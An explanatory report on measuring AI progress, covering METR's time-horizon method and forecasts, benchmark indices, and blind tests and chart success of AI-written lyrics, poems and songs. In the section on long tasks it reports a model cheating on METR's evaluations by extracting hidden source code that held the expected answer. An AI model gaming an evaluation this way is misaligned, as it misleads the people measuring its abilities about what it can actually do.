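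AI can also replace a developer on some tasks. About half of the test-passing fixes in METR's study were as acceptable as human work, and those came from older models. In the Bun project, AI wrote the code, but people still supervised it. Sumner says nobody would have done the rewrite without AI, so it didn't take work away from three engineers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures how far AI can automate complete freelance projects. These are much closer to paid work than a single bug fix, but a freelance project ends on delivery, while an employed developer may have to keep the same program running for years.

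None of these studies shows, or was designed to show, whether AI has replaced developers. At the company that doubled its output per developer, total output tripled, so the number of people opening pull requests must have grown by about half. Some of them may have been managers who had started to code again, and one company with an ambitious target is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. A convincing case would be a company that kept its software working and improving for several years with far fewer developers, counting those who review the code and decide what to build.

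## The time-horizon trend and how far it can be extended

The studies of working projects each cover one set of tools at one time, but forecasting requires the same measurement repeated over years. Benchmark scores are poor for this because models go from near zero to near full marks within a few years, after which the scores can't show further progress. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This length, called the 50% time horizon, was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

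### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The method has four steps:

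1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
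4. METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line through the points.

The curve in step 3 has the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

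The straight line in step 4 means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models released from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR (2026) warns that it isn't how long an AI can work by itself, and an AI usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance at each one. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

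The human times are for people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that counts as two hours on METR's scale might therefore take a maintainer 20 minutes.

### Testing the trend on a later model

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These rates and the original 207 days give very different forecasts, which can be checked against the result for a later model.

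If a model has a time horizon of *h* and the doubling time is *D* days, the forecast horizon *d* days later is *h* × 2^(*d*/*D*). The first row is the forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 346 days earlier, in February 2025, and had a horizon of 60 minutes. The second row is the same forecast based on OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025.

| Starting model | Forecast at 207 days | At 131 days | At 89 days | Opus 4.6, measured |
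|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 190 minutes | 375 minutes | 900 minutes | 719 minutes |
| o3 (121 minutes) | 325 minutes | 575 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 719 minutes |

The original rate was far too slow from either starting point. The 89-day rate comes closest if the forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 131-day rate comes closest if it starts from o3. A single model can lie above or below the trend line, and a forecast that starts from it carries that error forward.

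The measured figure is also uncertain. When METR (2026) left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 719 minutes to 431, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. With the 431-minute figure, the 131-day rate also gives the better forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop came from a few tasks of a type that Opus 4.6 does well.

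This comparison of the three rates favors the two faster ones, because METR calculated them in January 2026, partly from models released during the forecast period. Kwa and colleagues had noticed signs of faster growth earlier. Using only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 143 days, which gives a forecast of about 320 minutes, still less than half of what METR measured. A forecast made in early 2025 with the data then available would therefore have been too low.

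A later measurement tests the two faster rates more fairly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Astra came out about 210 days after Opus 4.6. From a starting point of 12 hours, the 207-day rate gives 24 hours, the 131-day rate 36 and the 89-day rate 62. A working week is about 40 hours, so the 131-day rate came closest this time.

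That is encouraging for the method, but "about a week" is a rounded, third-hand figure, and METR had changed the tasks again. The January change alone had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. A doubling time of three to four and a half months fits the results since early 2025, and the data don't support a much narrower range.

### Too few long tasks

The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. It estimated the rest, and according to its analysis about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take four. The estimates for the longest tasks are especially likely to be too high, because a task can rank among the longest either by being long or by being greatly overestimated. METR thinks that correcting for this could reduce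 Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though it is very unsure how large the effect is.

With so few long tasks, the estimated horizons depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves by mistake. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. The January figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 do not, but the correction affected earlier models less.

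Even the corrected curve can give counterintuitive results. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine instead of rising. Occasional failures at very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them makes it steeper and it crosses 50% sooner. The 80% horizon rose, as expected, and almost doubled.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. That range covers more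 than a year of growth at either of the two doubling times METR published in January.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared this with the time it took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models were crossing the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the fast growth in those years may have come from the small differences in difficulty between tasks, rather than from faster progress in AI.

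Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that nobody can assume tasks longer than those in the set will follow the same pattern. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a week and a month.

### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus, who proposed the 10,000-line programming test, objects to the 50% success threshold. Few employers would keep a programmer whose work failed half the time, so 50% horizons may be a poor guide to which jobs AI can do.

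Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6 the difference was about tenfold, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The gentle slope of METR's curve probably exaggerates that gap.

They reply that the 80% horizon has been growing about as fast, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. If that continues, requiring more reliability only delays the date when AI reaches a given horizon. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, which would take about a year at METR's latest rate.

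That works for 80%, but many programs have to be right 99% of the time or more, and METR doesn't measure that because it would need many more tasks. Estimates of the 99% horizon from the existing data don't deserve much trust. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 20 seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a different curve, in which an AI has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. On that curve the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for Opus 4.6. The same curve puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, which is a larger fraction than METR finds.

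How much reliability matters also depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a programmer needs half an hour to check the result. On average the programmer saves three and a half hours. If checking takes five hours, the programmer loses an hour on average. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest for code without good tests, and much weaker for a project like the translation of Bun.

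### Will the doubling continue?

The simplest argument for continued growth is that it has gone on for seven years and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. METR considered a logistic trend, which looks exponential at first and later levels off, but rejected it because the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling.

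A stronger argument for expecting the doubling time to get shorter is that AI now helps to build AI, so better models may speed up the work on their successors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study that used Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain.

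Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models. The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

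The main argument for expecting the trend to slow is that some of the recent gains can't be repeated. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems began as a small part of the cost of training a model. If it accounts for 1% of the cost, a developer can do ten times as much of it for 9% more money. Once it accounts for half, doing ten times as much makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Kwa and colleagues also say that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, although better algorithms might make up part of the difference.

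Longer tasks may also be harder to learn. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. METR's November update included such tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

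For self-contained programming tasks with a clear test of success, another year of doubling every three to four and a half months is more likely than a sudden slowdown, since growth has beaten the cautious forecast twice. Beyond a year or so, both sides are arguing about things nobody has measured. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty about the future comes from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real ones.

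### An index without hours

The research organisation Epoch AI measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score and doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. A statistical model estimates each AI's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the results that developers and testers have reported. Two AIs can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other AIs' results link those tests.

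The index can therefore cover many more skills than METR's tasks, and it remains usable when models become too capable for one benchmark to measure. But its units mean nothing by themselves, so nobody can say what a model with a score of 166 is able to do.

A single overall score can also hide differences that matter for code. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra has the highest overall score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A forecast about programming should use the software score, because the overall score ranks these two models in the wrong order for software.

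Some forecasters use ECI scores to estimate the time horizons, in hours, of models that METR hasn't tested. Among the models METR has measured, an increase of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. This method depends on the same relationship holding for models beyond the range of the data.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any existing measure can settle whether progress is speeding up. That would take a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Neither hours nor ECI points have been shown to work like that. They can still rank models, and a forecast that a model will pass a particular set of week-long tasks by a particular date doesn't need such a scale.

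### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these trends with figures from inside two AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI systems' monthly success rates on its researchers' real tasks from January to July, by task length. Google DeepMind then released similar figures for a single period. Naam calculates that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons he gets by converting ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

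Much of this gap could come from differences in whose time is measured. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's times are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code in METR's comparison. If OpenAI's task lengths are for its own staff and the same ratio applies, 16 minutes there would be 80 to 290 minutes on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. The rest could come from unclear goals and from quality standards that an automated test doesn't check.

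A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. The growth rate matters more. Naam read OpenAI's first figures as flat. OpenAI extended the series in November, and he now describes slow growth between June and October, far below METR's trend.

This is the best evidence against extending METR's trend to everyday work, but here researchers choose which tasks to give each model, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. Researchers may give a better model harder 16-minute tasks, or tasks they used to do themselves, so the success rate could stay flat even as the models improved. OpenAI could test this by giving an old model and a new one the same sample of past requests.

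### Why lyrics have no such scale

METR's method fails at the first step for lyrics, because the time a lyric takes to write is a poor guide to how hard it is. Length is a poor guide too, since six predictable verses may take a songwriter half an hour and a good four-line chorus may take a week. Two writers may also spend very different amounts of time on equally good choruses, and most of that time may go on lines they discard.

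METR could still time songwriters and fit a curve, but the result might mean nothing. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR tried its method on questions about videos and found that the time humans took was only weakly related to AI success. The formula for the curve shows why a weak relationship makes the horizon unreliable. With a steepness β of 1, raising a model's success rate at a given task length from 45% to 55% makes its horizon 1.5 times longer. If β is 0.1, because success barely depends on length, the same improvement makes the horizon 55 times longer, so a trend line through such horizons would mostly show noise.

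The second step is a problem too, since no software can mark a lyric as a success or a failure. The usual substitute is to show people two lyrics and ask which they prefer. Many such votes can produce a rating for each system. On the scale used in chess, a system rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons, whether their ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 2,100 and 2,000. The ratings would therefore stay the same if every system's lyrics improved by the same amount.

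Including lyrics by people would give the ratings a fixed standard of comparison. Researchers could test new systems every year against the same 200 professional lyrics and plot how often listeners preferred the AI's. A rise from 30% to 50% would mean that AI had matched that group of lyricists, for those listeners. But the share can't go above 100%, so it can't keep doubling, and listeners' tastes may change. They may also tire of phrases that AI overuses, which would lower the share even if the lyrics stayed the same.

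## Blind tests of lyrics, poems and songs

A yearly test of AI lyrics against the same professional lyrics would have to start with one good blind test, and such tests seem to be rare. In two studies from 2026, people rated lyrics that AI had written or helped to write, but neither study included lyrics written by people alone. The nearest evidence comes from poems, prose and whole songs. The best-known figure, that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music, comes from a streaming company's survey and is much weaker evidence than it seems.

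### Words that have to be sung

Unlike a poem, a lyric has to fit a tune, with stressed syllables on the strong beats. "Sunday morning" fits a four-note melody that goes strong, weak, strong, weak. "Tonight, again" also has four syllables, but the singer would have to sing "TO-night, A-gain". The words also have to be comfortable to sing, and a long high note is easier on the vowel in "far" than on the one in "his". A chorus has to bear repetition because it may come back three or four times. A listener also can't stop to reread a difficult line.

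For *CoLyricist*, Yoshida, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experienced hobby lyricists and found that fitting words to the melody was one of their hardest tasks. *CoLyricist* also mentions that the songwriter Townes Van Zandt wanted his words to work on paper, without a guitar. A test in which people read lyrics is fair to a writer like him, but it can't show whether anyone could sing them.

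In Cantonese, the pitch of a syllable is part of the word, so a tune that moves the wrong way can make a lyric hard to understand. Li, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ARIA*, built a system that writes Cantonese lyrics for a recorded melody. Cantonese has six tones, but in songs what matters is mainly whether a syllable is higher or lower than its neighbours. Lyricists have therefore long used a shorthand with only four heights:

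| Digit | Height when sung | Cantonese tones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | 4 |
| 2 | middle | 6 |
| 4 | fairly high | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | high | 1 and 2 |

The digits look out of order because each one stands for the pitch of its own Cantonese word, and the word for "three" has a higher tone than the word for "four".

One line in the study begins *jing4 jin4 si6 oi3 nei5*, "I still love you", where the numbers give the tones. In the shorthand this is 0-0-2-4-4, which suits a musical phrase with two low notes, a higher third note and two higher still. A lyricist who wants different words for the same phrase has to find five syllables with the same pattern.

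The system uses one model to estimate the pattern from the recording and a language model to write words that fit it. The first model gets 64% of the syllables exactly right, and the second follows that estimate closely even when the estimate is wrong. In one case the original line meant "Who is dancing, and who is singing?", with the pattern 0024 0024. The first model estimated 4433 4433, and the language model wrote a line meaning "We loved, yet were always too afraid to part". This line has no low syllables, and it stays level at the end of each half, where the original rises. It scored 0.19 out of 1 for tonal fit with the original pattern, but someone comparing the two lines on paper could easily prefer it.

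### Two studies of lyrics from 2026

Li and colleagues asked 12 Cantonese-speaking volunteers to rate lyrics for 40 short passages. Four AI systems wrote words for each passage from the same tone pattern, and the volunteers heard the sung melody but didn't know which system had written which words. They rated each lyric on five qualities and chose a favourite:

| System | Mean rating for lyric quality | Times preferred |
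|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' system | 3.28 | 160 |
| ToneCraft | 3.05 | 142 |
| SmBART | 2.76 | 89 |
| SongNet | 2.20 | 22 |

The researchers don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. They took the tone patterns from the lyrics of real songs, so a human lyric existed for every passage. Including it as a fifth option would have made this a blind test of AI against published lyricists. Without it, the ratings only show which of the four systems these volunteers liked best.

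Yoshida and colleagues tested CoLyricist, a writing tool that suggests ideas and rhymes, drafts lyrics and rewrites lines to fit a melody. Eight hobby lyricists and eight people who had never written a lyric used it to write words for two folk melodies, with 25 minutes for each. They had to write one song to thank a loved one and the other for a graduation party. Two outside judges, a professional producer and an experienced musician, then rated one song by each participant while listening to a synthetic voice sing it.

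The judges' average ratings were 3.06 and 2.81 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 4 is good. The researchers found no significant difference between beginners and experienced writers in overall quality or in how well the words fitted the melody. They conclude that the tool narrows the gap between the two groups, but everyone used it, so the study can't show how wide the gap would have been without it. With eight songs in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

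On average, beginners in the study accepted the tool's rewritten line without changes for 5.2 of the eight phrases in a song, compared with 2.8 for experienced writers. The beginners' songs, which had more AI wording, got roughly the same ratings as the experienced writers' songs. This suggests that the AI's lines were about as good as the experienced writers' own changes, but the evidence is weak because the AI's lines often started from the user's draft and the judges were lukewarm about all the songs.

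### Poems and prose

The best-known blind test of verse is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). It is now mostly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. Porter and Machery asked the model for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

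In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems, and overall they preferred the AI's. Porter and Machery think this is because the AI poems were simpler. They suggest that people who rarely read poetry could understand the AI poems at once, but mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine-made nonsense. The result shows that an early chatbot could please such readers, but not that it wrote as well as Chaucer, whose English is more than 600 years old and hard for modern readers to follow.

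Trained judges can reach the opposite verdict. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues compared three AI models with writers from graduate writing programmes. The models and the writers each produced prose passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages blind. When the models were given only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers' preferences were mixed.

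The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on each author's complete works. Experts now preferred the AI's passages. These are the experts' odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a higher number favours the AI:

| | Instructions and examples only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

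Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that AI was far behind trained writers. The researchers attribute much of the change to the AI losing habits, such as clichés, that had put experts off. A passage of 450 words is longer than many lyrics, so length alone shouldn't prevent the result from applying to lyrics. But prose doesn't have to rhyme or fit a tune, and the task was to imitate an author, which is easier to define than writing something good.

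### Can listeners pick out the AI song?

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played listeners pairs of songs, each with one song by AI and one by human musicians. The AI songs came from a Reddit forum where users of the song generator Suno post their work. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of independent artists on the music site Jamendo. Each listener heard two random pairs and two pairs that the researchers had matched because the songs sounded alike.

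The researchers kept the answers of 308 listeners who hadn't heard any of the songs before and had passed an attention check, which required them to recognise Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Among answers that named one song as the AI's, these were the shares that were right:

| Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 53% (no better than chance) |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, both with lyrics | 75% |

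These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. All of those answers were wrong or undecided. Across both kinds of pair, 60% of the answers that named one song were right. These correct answers made up 34% of all answers.

One possible reason similar songs were easier to tell apart is that a listener who compares a metal song with an electronic one can't tell whether a strange sound comes from the genre or the machine. But there were only ten similar pairs, and some may just have been easy. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of individual pairs and differences between listeners, the p-value for the effect of similarity was 0.10, which is weak evidence.

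Experience made more difference. In the same analysis, people who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer as people with less than a year's practice. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4.

The 75% figure doesn't establish that listeners recognized AI songs by their lyrics, because a song with lyrics also has a voice and the study can't separate the two. Listeners who explained their choices often mentioned lyrics, but they mentioned voices more. People may also have written some of the "AI" lyrics, since the researchers didn't exclude songs that carried the forum's label for human-written words.

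The results may also be out of date. The newest songs were from February 2025, and Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* points out that Suno had a more advanced model by the time the study appeared.

### What the 97% figure means

The music streaming company Deezer (2025) commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Participants listened to three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and said whether each was fully AI-generated. The company announced that 97% had "failed" but didn't explain how it had scored the answers.

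Participants passed only if they labelled all three tracks correctly, according to O'Brien's article in The Verge, *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. The Independent instead reports that 97% failed to pick the human-made track, which a random guess would get right a third of the time. O'Brien's version is more likely, because it fits Deezer's description of the task and Deezer gave him the tracks.

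Someone who flips a coin for each track has a 12.5% chance of passing (½ × ½ × ½). If all 9,000 people had done this, about 1,125 would have passed. Only about 270 did, which is too large a shortfall to be bad luck.

This doesn't mean that they heard the difference and got it backwards. Most people may simply assume that a song is human unless something sounds wrong. Suppose a listener hears no difference at all and calls any track AI with probability *q*. The listener has to say "AI" for two tracks and "human" for one, so the chance of passing is *q*²(1 − *q*):

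| How often the listener says "AI" | Chance of passing | Share of single tracks right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2% | 40% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 12.8% | 60% |

Listeners who can't hear any difference, and who say "AI" one time in five, would therefore produce almost exactly the announced result. They would also get 40% of individual tracks right. When O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, one passed, and 43% of the answers about individual tracks were right. These results fit the explanation, but ten people are too few to confirm it.

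Other explanations fit too. Several of O'Brien's listeners thought one track was so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they wrongly called it real. The human track may also have misled people. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock samples, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. With only three tracks, one misleading track could change the result for thousands of people.

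The survey shows that very few people could label all three tracks correctly, but not that 97% of people are unable to tell AI music from human music. A listener who labels 80% of tracks correctly would get all three right only 51% of the time (0.8³), and would otherwise be counted among those who can't tell the difference. To measure that ability, Ipsos would have had to play each person many more tracks and report how often they correctly identified each kind. Deezer also had a reason to like the result, since the same press release promotes its tool for detecting AI music.

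None of this is evidence about lyrics. The participants judged whole recordings, and Deezer didn't ask whether the words were any good.

### Choosing the entries and the judges

The outcome of most of these tests depends heavily on how the organisers choose the works. If a person picks the best of many AI lyrics, the test measures the model and the picker together. Suppose one in ten of a model's lyrics is better than a certain professional lyric. A single attempt wins 10% of the time, but the best of 20 attempts wins 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), provided the picker has the same taste as the judges. This is the same effect as pass@*k* in programming, except that no software can pick the best lyric.

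Porter and Machery avoided cherry-picking by keeping the first poems that ChatGPT wrote. The Suno songs in the study by Figueiredo and colleagues were ones that users had thought worth posting. That selection may be fair, because songwriters throw away drafts too, and it makes the test closer to what a songwriter could achieve with an AI tool. But a claim that AI writes good lyrics by itself needs a test of unselected output.

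The choice of human works matters just as much. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), Grötschla, Solak and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people which of two clips they preferred. Clips from Suno and its competitor Udio did better than human ones. The human clips came from independent artists on Jamendo, as in the study of song pairs. A comparison with hit songs could have turned out differently, but listeners might have recognised them. Every clip was a ten-second instrumental, so the study did not test lyrics.

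Whether to use lay or expert judges depends on the claim. Ordinary listeners are the right judges of whether the public will enjoy a lyric. Experts are more likely to notice clichés, because they have read or heard more of them, but they may also reward difficulty that an audience doesn't want. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked both groups, and the difference between their verdicts was one of the study's most useful findings.

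Telling judges which work is AI can change their ratings. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people rated a poem lower when told it was by AI. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that listeners in some studies liked certain types of music less when they knew it was AI-generated, while other studies found no bias either way. In the Deezer survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening to it. An AI lyric could therefore win a blind test and still do badly with listeners who know AI wrote it.

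### Sameness that a single comparison can't reveal

A judge who sees one AI lyric at a time can't tell whether the model writes much the same lyric every time. If a model builds each love song around one of 50 images, such as a train leaving or rain on a window, and uses them all equally often, two of its songs will share an image only 2% of the time. A judge who reads two would probably notice no repetition. Someone who reads 20 has a 99% chance of finding at least one repeated image, so a model that wins every paired comparison could still write a tiresome album.

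In the Cantonese study, Li and colleagues also measured this by calculating how similar each system's lyrics were to one another in meaning, with a higher number meaning more alike. The two systems that the volunteers liked best averaged 0.51 and 0.50, while SmBART, which came third, averaged 0.43. The favourites were therefore more repetitive by this measure, and the volunteers had no way to penalise them for it. Other measures of variety ranked the systems differently, and the researchers didn't report a figure for human lyrics, so these results don't show whether the systems repeat themselves more than people do.

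Users of CoLyricist noticed something similar. Three of the eight beginners said the tool's suggestions were too ordinary to stimulate their creativity. An experienced writer complained to Yoshida and colleagues that asking for new rhymes produced nothing new. Some experienced writers found even ordinary suggestions useful, because reacting to them helped them think of something better.

Researchers could test how alike a model's lyrics are by giving judges 20 lyrics from one model and 20 from different lyricists, then asking which set they would rather hear in full. A fair test would also include 20 lyrics by a single songwriter, because people repeat themselves too.

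### Training a model on people's taste

Lyrics have no equivalent of the verifiable reward that developers use for code, but training on human preferences can partly replace it:

1. The model writes two lyrics for the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of lyric that people choose.
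4. The developers train the lyric model by reinforcement learning, as they would for code, but use the reward model's score in place of the test result.

A common form of the reward model assumes that if two lyrics have scores *a* and *b*, people prefer the first with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Grötschla and colleagues used the same formula to rank music generators. Suno's best model scored 1.18 and Udio 0.58, so listeners should prefer Suno's clip about 65% of the time.

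At one minute per pair, collecting 100,000 choices takes almost 1,700 hours of human work. The choices are also noisy. A program that passes a test will normally pass it again, but the two judges of the CoLyricist songs agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44. If that is typical, each song would need about 12 judges for their average ratings to closely match those of another 12 judges (a correlation of 0.9).

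Preference training can also make a model's lyrics more alike. If 60% of people prefer a plain chorus and 40% a strange one, the reward model gives the plain chorus a higher score, and a lyric model trained only to maximise that score will write the plain one every time. Developers usually reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which preserves some variety but also limits how much the model can learn.

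Who votes matters for the same reason as who judges a blind test. If the voters rarely listen to a genre, the model learns what sounds good to outsiders. Professional songwriters could vote instead, but their time costs more and there are fewer of them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned their model directly on one author's books, so they didn't need votes. Developers could try this with a songwriter's catalogue, but they would have much less text. Two hundred songs of 250 words each come to 50,000 words including repeated choruses, about the length of a short novel.

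## AI songs on the music charts

Music charts record what people play and buy when nobody is testing them, but they lack the controls of a blind test, in which researchers choose the songs and the listeners. AI acts first reached the charts of the US magazine Billboard in 2025, and in November 2026 a song with an AI voice went to No. 1 on the Melon Top 100, the chart of Korea's largest streaming service. However, charts rank whole recordings rather than lyrics alone, and people wrote the lyrics of the Korean song.

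### Four acts

These are four of the best-known cases:

| Act | Chart and best position | What the chart counts | Words | Tune | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet (2025) | Hot Gospel Songs, No. 21 | US streams, radio play and sales of gospel songs | Telisha Jones | Suno | Suno |
| Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" (2025) | Country Digital Song Sales, No. 1 | US downloads of country songs | unknown | unknown, probably AI | AI |
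| Fenix Flexin, "Rubberz" (2026) | Billboard Hot 100, No. 58 | US streams, radio play and sales of all songs | disputed | probably AI | disputed, probably AI |
| Meomuru, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" (2026) | Melon Top 100, No. 1 | listening on one Korean service | Lee Yong-seok and Choi Seong-hyeok | accounts differ | Suno |

Xania Monet is a virtual R&B singer. Pulse's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) reports that Telisha Jones, a poet and designer, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to create the rest of the song. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) reports that Monet appeared on Adult R&B Airplay, a chart that counts radio plays and so depends on what stations choose to broadcast. Monet's success is evidence that Suno can set a poet's words to music that people like, but because Jones wrote the lyrics, it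 doesn't show whether a model could have written them.

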